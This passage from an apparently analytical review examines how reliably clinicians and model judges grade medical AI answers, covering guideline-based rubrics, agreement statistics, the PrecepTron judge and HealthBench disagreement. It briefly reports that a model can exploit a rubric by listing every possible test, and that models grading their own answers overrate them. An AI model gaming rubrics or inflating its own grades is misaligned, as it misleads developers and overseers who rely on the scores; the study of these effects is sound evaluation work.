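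Agreement without a checklist can be very low. In *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions*, 79 reviewers looked for errors in the records of patients at 20 English hospitals, and 800 records got two reviews. The reliability of an individual review was 0.131 for errors in treatment and 0.003 for errors in assessing the patient. For trusts, the organizations that run English hospitals, the figures were 0.883 and 0.138, close to what the Spearman-Brown formula gives for an average of 50 reviews. Averaging therefore made the treatment figures useful for comparing trusts, but reviewers agreed too little about assessment for even 50 reviews to help much.

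Implicit review sometimes does better. *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care* reports fair to good agreement between two specialists who reviewed 178 children's emergency visits. Their scores were also associated with how often medication errors occurred, which the researchers measured explicitly, so the two methods can detect some of the same problems.

Checklists are weak at detecting unnecessary care. Of the 47 fever indicators, 46 were for care that should be given. The other was for not giving antibiotics to well children aged three or over with no obvious source of infection. A doctor who ordered every test for every feverish child would meet most of the testing indicators, but a colleague reading the whole record might object to the unnecessary tests.

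The same weakness affects rubrics for AI. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) had nine primary care physicians write plans for 200 invented patients. A model judge rated only 50.5% of the plans as fully in line with guidance, mostly because of omissions. The researchers caution that physicians write short notes and leave some tests for later visits, whereas a model can list every test without penalty, which is one way to exploit a rubric.

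An answer can also match a guideline and still be dangerous. In a study of the *safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* system at 16 Kenyan clinics, physicians reviewed 1,469 records. The system's patient management advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them, but the safety review still found actively harmful advice. A rubric therefore needs criteria for what an answer must not include.

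### The case for guideline-based rubrics

HealthBench's criteria came from physicians' opinions. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* that relying on these opinions risks turning regional biases and individual physicians' habits into the standard. They want to link each criterion to a specific version of a clinical guideline and give more weight to criteria with better evidence. The evidence ratings would come from GRADE, a system that covers both how certain the evidence is and how strong a recommendation should be. The patient's circumstances could override a criterion, and later outcomes would feed back into the reward.

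The proposal matters most where local care differs from the care most rubric writers know. Mutisya and colleagues point to poor coverage of neglected tropical diseases and to guidelines that don't suit the region. A companion paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (Mutisya, 2025), describes building test questions from Kenya's national guidelines instead.

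Guidelines would also make disputes easier to settle, because clinicians who disagree about a criterion could at least read the same source passage. *GAPS* (2025), which describes a medical benchmark with guideline-based rubrics, argues that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without explaining why some mattered more than others.

Cost is another argument for using written guidelines. Bergamaschi and colleagues used Google's Gemini models to turn 354 US topics from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians, into 32,621 patient scenarios with grading criteria. Software and language models checked the results against the source, but specialists did not check each scenario.

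Weighting criteria by evidence is the least convincing part of the proposal. Researchers can't ethically make sick babies wait to find out how much delay harms them, so the evidence for urgent assessment may always be limited. If weights depended only on how certain the evidence is, urgent assessment could count for less than a well-studied but minor point, such as which medicine lowers a fever faster.

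*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by basing weights on clinical importance and possible harm, and storing the certainty of the evidence separately. The benchmark has 6,411 criteria, and each one that contains a medical claim is linked to a passage in a particular version of a guideline or similar source.

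It also tests whether physicians agree on such criteria. Three senior physicians who had not written the rubrics independently made 1,296 judgments about one model's answers. The researchers compared each physician's judgments with those of the other two, and a fourth physician decided where those two disagreed. Average kappa was 0.81, about the same as in the RAND audit. But the three physicians' kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 on whether an answer had correctly applied the evidence to the patient. The linked guideline gave them the rule, but they still had to judge whether the answer had used it properly.

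The links also affected what the rubric rewarded. Some criteria required an answer to state the relevant rule and name a source for it, although the prompts had asked only for an interpretation of the case. A model could therefore reach the right conclusion and lose points for leaving out a citation. On average, the ten models tested earned 16.5% of the points for these criteria and 36.6% of the points for applying the evidence.

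### Where guidelines fall short

Guidelines sometimes conflict. Holt and colleagues cite a review of seven guidelines on relieving fever symptoms in children, which shared seven recommendations and differed on ten. The usual remedy is to specify which country's guidance applies. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) uses rubrics drawn mainly from British and American guidance and acknowledges that they may not transfer to other health systems. If a user doesn't say where they live, a rubric could include only the recommendations that the main guidelines share, but then it couldn't be used to grade the disputed points. Zhao and colleagues had experts settle the conflicts that remained. This is still opinion, but the experts give it in writing, once for each criterion, so each rater doesn't have to decide again for every answer.

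In *CareTrack*, a letter about the Australian adult audit, Mackay (2012) objected that many guidelines rest only on expert opinion. One view then becomes the gold standard, and care based on another counts as deficient. A rubric can partly allow for this by accepting reasonable alternatives. Bergamaschi and colleagues' scale gives full marks for a different but clinically appropriate choice, though the grader then has to decide what is appropriate.

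Guidelines can go out of date quickly. Of 283 US topics in *BMJ Best Practice* revised between December 2025 and September 2026, 140 had substantive clinical changes. When Bergamaschi and colleagues gave models the old edition to read, their answers followed the new guidance much less often than when they had no guideline. The experiment changed the models' prompts, not their training, but a rubric that rewards outdated treatment would presumably push a model in the same direction.

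If developers record the version of each source, they can find the criteria that a revision affects, although Zhao and colleagues haven't yet tried this on successive versions. AI may also help guideline writers work faster. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents gather and assess the evidence and call in experts when extracted data are inconsistent or certainty ratings differ. But correcting a rubric doesn't change a model that has already been trained. Developers would have to retrain the model or give it the new guidance to read. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' tests, giving models guidance to read raised adherence by an average of 15 percentage points.

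**Several illnesses.** *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out that guidelines usually account for only some of the facts a clinician can see. Participants in CareTrack Australia had an average of 2.9 of the 22 conditions it audited. Those conditions can form 231 pairs and 1,540 groups of three, so nobody is likely to write a rule for every combination.

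Exceptions can cover the most common clashes. For example, CareTrack's surveyors could exempt a patient with asthma from an indicator that called for beta-blockers, heart drugs that can make asthma worse. In *CareTrack*, the audit's researchers replied to critics that their indicators allowed for "virtually all contingencies" where these might matter. That seems optimistic, because they also relied on surveyors to spot exceptions nobody had listed. Mutisya and colleagues' override also requires someone to judge when a patient's other illnesses justify using it. That judgment is similar to deciding how evidence applies to a patient, on which Zhao and colleagues' physicians agreed least.

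Criteria can cover some kinds of uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues matched the wording of their criteria to the strength of the evidence and distinguished a result that is "suggestive of" a disease from one that is "diagnostic of" it. Graders can then mark down a model that presents a possibility as a fact. But the criteria don't specify how plainly a model should tell a frightened parent that it can't know what is wrong with the baby.

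For tone, the best reply is to use guidelines only for what they cover and have clinicians or parents grade the rest.

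## How well clinicians agree when they grade AI answers

Nurses who checked hospital records against written criteria mostly agreed with one another, while physicians who judged negligence mostly did not. Published agreement figures for clinicians who grade AI answers cover nearly that whole range. Some of the spread comes from what the clinicians had to judge, but much of it comes from how researchers measured agreement and which answers they included.

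In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026), 15 clinicians rated AI output on ten qualities, such as accuracy, safety and empathy. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026), five senior specialists scored reports that AI models and practising physicians had written about patients. In *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao for pediatric IgA vasculitis*, two reviewers scored chatbots' answers about a childhood disease of the blood vessels. The table compares these studies with three others.

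| Study | What the clinicians graded | Graders | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckley and colleagues | Diagnosis, reasoning and management, in five tasks | 11 in all | Varies by task, up to 19 points | 67% to 95% within a set margin; weighted kappa 0.66 to 0.92 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Whether a short answer is correct | 10 | Correct or incorrect | Kappa 0.61 |
| Philipp and colleagues | How hard the question is | 10 | Easy, medium or hard | Krippendorff's alpha 0.21 |
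| *ClinConsensus* | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Groups of 90 and 45 | Met or not met | Macro-F1 0.71 to 0.84 |
| Cornelisse and colleagues | Ten qualities of text, images and video | 3 or 4 per scenario | Four points | 31% to 53% identical grades; AC2 0.49 to 0.80 |
| Xie and colleagues | Nine parts of a patient report | 5 | Five points | ICC 0.75 to 0.94 for the average of five |
| *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao for pediatric IgA vasculitis* | Quality and clarity of patient information | 2 | Structured scales | ICC 0.77 to 0.95 for one reviewer |

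When physicians only have to choose between two answers, the nearest comparison is Lyu and colleagues' figure of 70%. Agreement may be slightly higher among experts in AI safety, where Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) estimate in *TASTE* that a human choosing the better of two proposals would match experts' choices 77% of the time.

### How close counts as agreement

Buckley and colleagues assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of physicians' scores from seven earlier studies. The scored answers came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The next table shows how often physicians agreed with each other on each task, and how often model judges agreed with the physicians. The researchers trained one of these judges, PrecepTron, themselves.

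| Task | Physicians: agreement | Physicians: weighted kappa | Three commercial models: agreement | PrecepTron: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management cases | 95% | 0.90 | 71% to 84% | 80% |
| Published diagnostic puzzles | 92% | 0.68 | 74% to 87% | 92% |
| Emergency patients | 88% | 0.66 | 86% to 91% | 91% |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 0.83 | 75% to 82% | 81% |
| Diagnostic reasoning cases | 67% | 0.92 | 28% to 68% | 61% |

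The task with the lowest agreement has the highest kappa, which is possible because scores could differ slightly and still count as agreeing. Physicians graded the diagnostic reasoning cases with a 19-point rubric that gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Two scores agreed if they differed by no more than 10% of the maximum score, so scores two points apart counted as a disagreement.

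The weighted kappa compares the squared differences between physicians' scores with the spread of scores across all the answers. If the scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, a kappa of 0.92 would mean that two physicians typically differed by about 1.6 points. The physicians could easily tell strong reasoning from weak, even though their scores often differed by more than the 10% margin.

The published puzzles show the opposite pattern. Physicians scored answers from 0 to 5 by how close the listed diagnoses came to the true one, and scores within one point counted as agreement. Most answers scored well, and the average was 88% of the maximum. If 70% of scores were 5, 15% were 4, and the rest were split evenly among 3, 2 and 0 (the scale has no 1), two physicians scoring at random in those proportions would agree within a point 75% of the time. The 92% they achieved would then be only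 about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement, in line with the kappa of 0.68.

For the management cases, the researchers compared physicians' total scores over several questions, so a generous mark on one question could cancel out a harsh one on another. But kappa was still 0.90 when they calculated it on the separate questions, so physicians did agree well on this task.

In Cornelisse and colleagues' study, the results also depend on how close two grades must be to count as agreement. Their tool, OMNI, asks clinicians whether an output is accurate, safe, complete and so on, with four grades from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and a "not applicable" option. The clinicians rated images and videos, letters from cancer specialists to family doctors, and answers to health questions from Reddit and to training questions for pharmacists. Pairs of clinicians gave the same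 grade 31% to 53% of the time, depending on the scenario. When the researchers merged the two positive grades and the two negative ones, agreement rose to between 59% and 80%. They conclude that much of the variation was in the strength of the ratings rather than their direction.

That is partly right, but merging grades also raises the agreement expected by chance. On the Reddit questions, clinicians rated one model's answers positively more than 90% of the time for nine of the ten qualities. Two clinicians who each gave 90% positive ratings at random would agree 82% of the time. Chance agreement was lower for the whole scenario because the scenario also included replies from Reddit users tagged as physicians, which received far more negative ratings.

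The third measure, AC2, extends Gwet's AC1 to ordered scales. With the weights that Cornelisse and colleagues chose, two grades one step apart on a four-point scale count as 89% agreement (1 − 1/3²). Two clinicians who always differed by one step would therefore score 89% before the correction for chance.

Merging the grades makes sense for checking whether a system's answers are broadly acceptable, but it is less suitable for training. In training, 16 answers to one question from a good model might differ only between "agree" and "strongly agree", and many of these clinicians' disagreements were between those two grades.

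### One specialist or the average of five

Xie and colleagues used 60 real outpatient cases from traditional Chinese medicine, in which practitioners classify a patient's pattern of symptoms and prescribe herbs to match. Sixteen AI models each wrote a report on every case, and 60 physicians each wrote reports on six cases. Five specialists then scored nine parts of each report from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it. They had a shared rubric and could consult the diagnosis and prescription the patient had actually received.

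The researchers report intraclass correlations of 0.75 to 0.94 and call the scoring highly reliable. But these figures describe the average of five specialists. The Spearman-Brown formula, turned round once more, gives the reliability of one:

r = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

R is the reliability of the average rating and k is the number of raters. When R is 0.94 for five specialists, the reliability of a single specialist is 0.94 / (5 − 3.76) = 0.76, but it falls to 0.37 when R is 0.75. The table applies the formula to six of the nine parts.

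| Part of the report | Average of five, all reports | One specialist, all reports | One specialist, physicians' reports only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western diagnosis | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Chinese medicine diagnosis | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Medical advice | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dosage | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Prescription | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| How to take the medicine | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

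The published figures suit Xie and colleagues' purpose, which was to compare models on average scores, but not training on one specialist's grades.

Even the single-specialist figures for all reports probably overstate how reliably one specialist can grade answers from a single good model, because the reports varied enormously in quality. One model, BianCang, gave 42 of the 60 patients the same diagnosis, an error a specialist can easily mark down. The physicians' reports probably differed less from one another, and the reliability of a single specialist's prescription score falls to 0.29 for those reports.

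The scores for how to take the medicine show the same effect. The five-specialist reliability was 0.645 for the models' reports and 0.643 for the physicians', but 0.748 for the two sets combined. The combined figure is higher because several models scored more than a point above the physicians on this part, which widened the range of quality, not because the specialists became more consistent.

### Whether a known answer helps

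We might expect clinicians to agree most when a known answer determines the grade, and least when they have to judge risk, completeness or tone. Studies in which the same people made several kinds of judgment test this better than comparisons between studies, because different studies also use different scales, raters and answers.

Philipp and colleagues had ten German physicians grade five AI models' answers to 200 questions from medical students' flashcards. The physicians could see the reference answers, but they did not practise together or discuss the cases. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 for whether an answer was correct and 0.21 for whether the question was easy, medium or hard, for which there was no key. Eight of the physicians worked in neurology departments, while the flashcards prepared students for a general medical exam, so their difficulty ratings may have depended on what each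 physician still remembered.

This supports the idea, although difficulty is a property of the question, not the AI's answer. Even with the reference answer in front of them, pairs of physicians disagreed on 16% of the answers. The instructions accepted different wording but required an answer to be "sufficiently complete", which left room for judgment. The researchers had also drawn 80% of the questions from those where no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word, so agreement on an ordinary sample might be higher.

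The agreement figure leaves out answers that either physician declined to grade for lack of expertise. Across the full set of 3,800 questions, the median physician declined 3% of the answers to the easiest questions and 14% of the answers to the hardest. If a developer trains a model on those questions, someone still has to grade the answers that physicians declined.

Xie and colleagues' results fit the idea less well. The specialists were most consistent on the two diagnoses, which they could compare with those in the patient's record, and least consistent on how to take the medicine. But medical advice, an open-ended category, ranked third for consistency among the nine parts. In the physicians' reports alone it ranked fifth, still well ahead of the prescription.

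In *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao for pediatric IgA vasculitis*, two reviewers agreed closely without an answer key.

 

In that study, the reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.77 for understandability and higher for the other four measures. Structured scales can apparently make ratings of a subjective quality fairly consistent, at least between two people grading three chatbots of differing quality.

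The same study also recorded whether each of 96 answers left out clinically relevant information, and the researchers later revised these scores. The revision cleared 12 answers and newly marked 15 as having omissions, for a final total of 16. The first scores must therefore have marked 13 answers, only one of which was still marked after the revision. Although the totals are similar, the two sets of scores agree slightly less often than expected by chance (kappa −0.09). The reviewers may have changed their definition of an omission, in which case which answers were marked depended almost entirely on the definition.

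### When advice is only implied

*ClinConsensus* provides much more evidence about completeness. It is a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria for grading an answer. To test the grading, the paper compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about answers from 11 models. The first group consisted mostly of residents, who are still in training, and the second of more senior physicians.

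They measured agreement with macro-F1. For each label, "met" and "not met", F1 is:

F1 = 2 × decisions where both groups gave the label / (times group one gave it + times group two gave it)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 across models, with a mean of 0.77. Each group marked about half of the criteria as met, which makes macro-F1 almost the same as percent agreement. A mean of 0.77 therefore corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.54, well below the 0.80 that nurses reached when they checked American medical records.

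Some of the worst disagreements were about advice that an answer implied but did not spell out. In one case, a patient with diabetes reported dizziness, chest tightness on exertion and nearly fainting. Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the warning signs and gave a plausible overview, but left several practical points general or unstated. The criteria asked for specifics, such as when to seek emergency care and a warning against changing medication without a doctor. Agreement on this answer, measured by macro-F1, was 0.25. If both groups had graded at random, it would have been about 0.5, so one group was probably applying a much stricter rule to the whole answer. Macro-F1 was 0.92 for another model's answer to the same case.

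A rater would face the same choice if a chatbot told the parent of the feverish ten-week-old that "young babies with a fever can become ill quickly". One physician could read this as advice to take the baby in now, and another could say that it doesn't tell the parent what to do.

The researchers suggest that agreement was lower for some models because of such borderline answers. The number of graders may also have mattered. In the senior group, 21 to 31 physicians graded each of the four models with the highest agreement, but only 4 to 12 graded each of the other seven. With so few graders, one or two unusually strict physicians could lower a model's agreement figure.

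GRAND-ROUNDS is the main evidence that agreement does not depend on a known answer. Physicians had the lowest kappas on the puzzles and emergency patients, where they checked for a known diagnosis. Kappa reached 0.90 on the management cases, which often have no single right answer. Skewed scores explain part of this difference, but the management cases also had a separate rubric for every question, listing what earned points.

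A known answer helps clinicians agree, but a detailed scoring rule can apparently help as much. Clinicians agree less when they have to supply the standard themselves. In Cornelisse and colleagues' study, clinicians had to imagine an expert's response before grading each output, and eight of the 15 said they were only "somewhat confident" about doing so.

### What "physician-level" means for a model judge

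A model can agree with physicians more often than they agree with one another without being a better judge. Suppose two physicians share a standard, but each departs from it at random on 13% of criteria. They will agree with each other on 77% of criteria (1 − 2 × 0.13 × 0.87). A model that always applies the standard will agree with each of them on 87%, because only the physician makes random errors.

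This may explain a result in *ClinConsensus*. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on physicians' decisions. Its macro-F1 was 0.84 against one group of physicians and 0.81 against the other, while the two groups scored 0.77 against each other. The researchers tested it on answers from models it had not seen in training but did not separate the training and test data by case, so it may also have learned how these physicians read particular criteria. GPT-5.1, which had no such training, scored 0.78 and 0.74. It was also stricter than the physicians, marking 37% of criteria as met, compared with 51% and 54% for the two groups.

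*MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical tests for language models, reports a similar pattern, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43 between clinicians and 0.47 between clinicians and a jury of models. Because the clinicians agreed so little with each other, the jury's slightly higher figure is weak evidence that it grades well.

For a fairer comparison, Philipp and colleagues held out one physician at a time and compared that physician's grades with the majority view of the other nine. Average kappa was 0.71, higher than the 0.61 between pairs of physicians, because a majority of nine is less erratic than one colleague. The best model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.69 against the majority of all ten. It would have appeared to beat the physicians if the researchers had compared it with the 0.61 for pairs.

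They also found that four of the five models that graded their own answers overrated them, marking them correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic bias of this kind among three larger models, so the problem may depend on the model and the task. This bias would matter to a developer who uses a model to grade its own training answers.

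The three commercial models that Buckley and colleagues tested as judges, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the physicians' rubrics but often scored differently from the physicians and from one another. On the diagnostic reasoning cases, physicians and Gemini both gave an average of 74% of the maximum score, while GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude 57%. The judges' strictness also varied between sets of cases, which makes it harder for a developer to correct for. Claude was the harshest of the three on the published puzzles and the most lenient on the emergency patients.

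A judge that is equally strict with every answer to a question does no harm in training, but it would still fail most tests of agreement within 10%. The percentages don't show how much of the disagreement came from this uniform strictness.

### Training a judge on a few cases

Buckley and colleagues built PrecepTron from Qwen3-32B, an open model small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware. They added a small set of trainable weights for each rubric and left the original weights unchanged. They trained on 20% of the cases for most tasks and on only two cases for the smallest tasks.

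Physicians had given far more high scores than low ones, so the researchers repeated examples with the rarer scores during training. When they skipped this step, kappa on the consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because the judge gave the most common scores more often. Percent agreement barely changed, so a developer could not have found the problem from that measure alone.

Training raised agreement with physicians by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the task. Giving the original model five scored examples in its prompt was less reliable, and lowered agreement on the consultation notes from 76% to 67%.

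The judge PrecepTron matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians on three of the five tasks. It fell short on diagnostic reasoning (61% against 67%) and by a wider margin on management (80% against 95%). On the emergency patients, training raised agreement from 87% to 91% but lowered kappa from 0.68 to 0.60, so it is doubtful that training improved the judge there.

The comparison also favours the judge, PrecepTron. Buckley and colleagues compared its scores with the score the physicians had agreed on, or with their average if there was no agreed score, but they compared the physicians with one another. As in the German study, an agreed or average score is easier to match than another physician's score. A fairer test would compare a held-out physician with the same agreed score.

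PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new grading by physicians. This is useful for testing new models against old results, but it doesn't confirm that the original graders were right.

PrecepTron gave full marks to one GPT-5 answer that missed the diagnosis, which may reflect leniency that PrecepTron learned from the physicians. The researchers gave GPT-5 only the first few words of a case about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue. GPT-5 suggested an overactive thyroid and two common heart rhythm disturbances, but the woman had an abnormal passage between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart, a complication of an earlier heart procedure.

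That case came from an experiment in which GPT-5 saw gradually more of each case and PrecepTron scored its answers. On four of five management questions, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available points after reading about 40 words or fewer, and on three of them it needed fewer than ten. One excerpt stopped mid-word, at "A 50 year-old woman with alcoholic cirrh", and the question was whether to drain fluid from her abdomen and chest.

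The questions often contained important details, which may explain some of these scores. Buckley and colleagues also suspect that the rubrics give credit for good guesses. If so, physicians agreed most on a task where a model could score well with almost no information about the patient. But PrecepTron matched physicians on only 80% of the management cases, so physicians might have given these answers lower scores.

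## Random error, principled disagreement and shared error

Two physicians may grade the same answer differently because they want different things from it or because one of them was tired. They may also agree and both be wrong. Agreement figures don't distinguish these cases, but developers need to, because collecting more grades reduces only some kinds of error.

Suppose a panel of doctors grades a reply to the parent of the feverish ten-week-old for tone, on a scale from 1 to 5. A doctor who gives it 4 in the morning might have given it 3 after a night shift. This is random error, variation that follows no pattern. If random error has a standard deviation of 1 point for a single grade, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points for the average of four grades and 0.25 for the average of 16.

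Principled disagreement arises because raters hold different, stable standards. Some doctors might always rate the reply 2 because it could frighten the parent, while others always rate it 4 because a frightened parent will go to hospital. The average is 3 if the panel is evenly split, and 3.5 if three quarters of the doctors give it a 4. Adding doctors makes the average steadier, but it still depends on which doctors the developer recruits.

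Shared error is a mistake that all the raters share. If every doctor on the panel believes that calm wording gets more babies to hospital, when in fact it leads parents to wait, all the grades are wrong in the same direction. Averaging the grades doesn't reduce this error, but it does reduce the random variation around it, so the wrong average looks more precise.

| Kind of error | If the same doctor grades again | If another doctor grades | Average of many doctors |
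|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | The grade may change | The grade may change | The error shrinks |
| Principled disagreement | The grade stays the same | The grade depends on the doctor's standard | Reflects the mix of standards on the panel |
| Shared error | The grade stays wrong | The grade is wrong in the same way | Stays wrong |

### Kinds of noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide disagreement differently, into level noise and pattern noise. Level noise is variation in how severe raters are on average. Pattern noise is variation in how raters respond to particular cases, such as when a generally lenient doctor is harsh about one kind of answer. Together they make up system noise, the total variation in judgments of the same case. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) applies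 these terms to medicine.

Pattern noise has two parts. Stable pattern noise recurs whenever a rater sees a particular kind of case, while occasion noise comes from passing conditions such as fatigue. Dlugos and colleagues give an example of stable pattern noise in which a doctor who once missed an important diagnosis in a farmer refers every farmer with chest pain for an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. If a late-running clinic leads the same doctor to tell another patient that the pain is only a muscle strain, that is occasion noise.

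In this scheme, occasion noise is random error, and shared error is bias, the average error that remains when the noise is removed. Principled disagreement can appear as level noise or stable pattern noise, but so can unprincipled disagreement. Statistics can show that a difference is stable, but not that the rater has a good reason for it. The doctor's habit with farmers, for example, is stable, but few colleagues would defend it as a standard of care. Similarly, a physician who never gives a 5 may have high standards or may just dislike the top of the scale.

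### Where the disagreement in HealthBench comes from

The largest study of this question, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), reanalyses data from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI answers to health questions. Physicians had marked whether answers met particular criteria in order to check the test's automatic grader. Borgohain and Mariathas examined 60,896 of these grades from 186 physicians. The grades covered 29,511 cases, each pairing an answer with one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

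Borgohain and Mariathas then estimated how much of the variation in pass-or-fail grades came from each source. Differences in physicians' overall strictness accounted for only 2.4%. That is a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in pass rate, so if the average physician passed 76% of cases, a fairly strict one passed about 69%. Leaving out the votes of seven unusual physicians reduced the rate of splits by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences in how hard the criteria were to meet accounted for 15.8% of the variation, and the remaining 81.8% was unexplained.

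They interpret the unexplained part as pattern noise plus occasion noise, but it must also include real differences between answers, because their statistical model has no term for the individual answer. If one answer tells the user to call an ambulance and another doesn't, two physicians may agree that the first meets the criterion and the second fails it. Grades should reflect this kind of difference, but in the model it counts as unexplained.

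The published figures allow a rough correction. For pass-or-fail grades, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree. Pairs disagree about 22% of the time, so this variance is about 0.11, or 61% of the total variance of 0.181. Subtracting the 2.4% for strictness leaves about 58%.

| Source of variation in grades | Share |
|---|---|
| Some criteria are harder to meet | 15.8% |
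| Some answers meet a criterion better than others, and physicians agree | About 23% |
| Some physicians are stricter overall | 2.4% |
| Other splits between physicians | About 58% |

So most of the variation does come from disagreement, but considerably less than 81.8%.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for features that predict which cases physicians disagree on. Medical specialty made little difference, and judgmental wording in a criterion raised disagreement slightly. The rate of disagreement ranged from 19% for criteria about expressing uncertainty to 30% for criteria about asking the user for more information. Given one split case and one unanimous case, a model that used features such as answer length identified the split case only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions based on numerical representations of the full text were no better than guessing.

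The clearest result concerns uncertainty. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the users' messages by whether anything was uncertain and whether more information would help. Borgohain and Mariathas could match these labels to 8,526 cases:

| What the user's message left uncertain | Cases that split physicians |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.2% |
| Only questions that medicine itself can't settle | 13.4% |
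| Something that more information could settle | 28.0% |

Physicians therefore disagreed no more often when the medicine was uncertain than when there was no uncertainty. This may be because they can agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty and can check whether it does. Missing information, by contrast, can lead physicians to judge the same reply differently because they imagine different patients. If a parent writes only that "my baby has a fever", one physician may picture a ten-week-old and another a toddler, and a reply that is sensible for the toddler can be dangerous for the ten-week-old.

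Missing information more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, but it explained only about 3% of the variation in whether they did. Physicians agreed on many cases with missing information and disagreed on many that were complete.

### Why two grades per case are not enough

The unexplained splits could be random error, principled disagreement or a mixture. The data can't tell us which, because 94% of cases had exactly two graders and no physician graded the same case twice. At least three different explanations would produce the same 22% rate of splits:

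| Possible explanation | Pairs that split | Twenty physicians per case | Same physician grading twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physicians share a standard, but each slips at random on 12.6% of cases | 22% | Large majorities on nearly every case | Changes 22% of grades |
| On 44% of cases, half of physicians always pass the answer and half always fail it | 22% | Near-even splits on 44% of cases | Changes no grades |
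| On 44% of cases, every physician is undecided and could go either way | 22% | Near-even splits on 44% of cases | Changes 22% of grades |

If more physicians graded each case, researchers could distinguish occasional slips from cases that divide the profession. To learn whether physicians on a divided case hold firm opposing views or are mostly undecided, researchers would need the same physicians to grade it again.

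Another test counts against a simple version of the second explanation. Borgohain and Mariathas let each physician's strictness vary by criterion, so that a physician could be consistently strict about emergency referrals and lenient about tone. The unexplained share stayed at 81.8%. If physicians do fall into firm camps, the camps seem to form around particular answers rather than criteria.

Borgohain and Mariathas show that the features they tried don't predict disagreement between physicians. They conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural", but their evidence doesn't establish this, because we would expect the same result if much of the disagreement were random. They acknowledge that they can't separate structural from random disagreement, and recommend testing whether physicians agree with themselves when they repeat a judgment.

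### When the same clinician judges twice

Studies outside AI suggest that clinicians often change their opinions when they judge the same case again. Dlugos and colleagues describe research by Rutkow and colleagues in which surgeons gave opinions on the same 19 test cases twice. In 12 of the cases, at least 20% of the opinions changed.

Borgohain and Mariathas point to a similar result for breast biopsies. Forty-nine pathologists read the same 60 slides twice, at least nine months apart. They repeated their own diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 53% of the time for atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells. Different pathologists agreed with one another on atypia 43% of the time, only slightly less often than they agreed with themselves, so most of the disagreement about atypia could have arisen even if they all applied the same standards.

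Borgohain and Mariathas use this result to suggest that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of the unexplained variation in HealthBench. That is little more than a guess, since reading borderline cells under a microscope is very different from checking an answer against a criterion.

Clearer rules seem to help clinicians give the same verdict when they judge a case again. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* describes a course in which pathologists judged whether the share of tumour cells carrying the protein PD-L1 was above a fixed cut-off. On a second reading, they gave the same verdict 96% of the time with a cut-off of 1% and 91% of the time with a cut-off of 50%. But the second reading was only a day after the first, so they may have remembered some samples.

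Few studies have clinicians grade the same AI answers twice. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues, 2025), three physicians compared answers from different models on factual accuracy, clinical relevance and conciseness. They could choose one answer, call the comparison neutral or reject all the answers. When they repeated the task two weeks later, they changed about 17% of their choices. The intraclass correlation between the two rounds was 0.93 for one physician, 0.65 for another and 0.60 for the third.

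In a comparison of a small medical model with GPT-4o, the physicians agreed with themselves far more than with one another. The single-rater correlation between physicians was only 0.08 for factual accuracy. This pattern is the opposite of the one for atypia, and it suggests that each physician had a stable view of which answer was more accurate, but that these views differed between physicians.

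This evidence is thin, because the study had only three physicians and the correlation of 0.08 comes from 50 comparisons. The physicians may have remembered some answers after two weeks, which would make their views look more stable than they were. Three of the four researchers work for John Snow Labs, which made the medical models, though this gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate disagreement. Still, the two results show that we can't assume the same mixture of random error and stable differences for every task. A developer can find out the mixture for a particular task by giving some graders the same answers again after a few weeks.

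### Three psychiatrists with three outlooks

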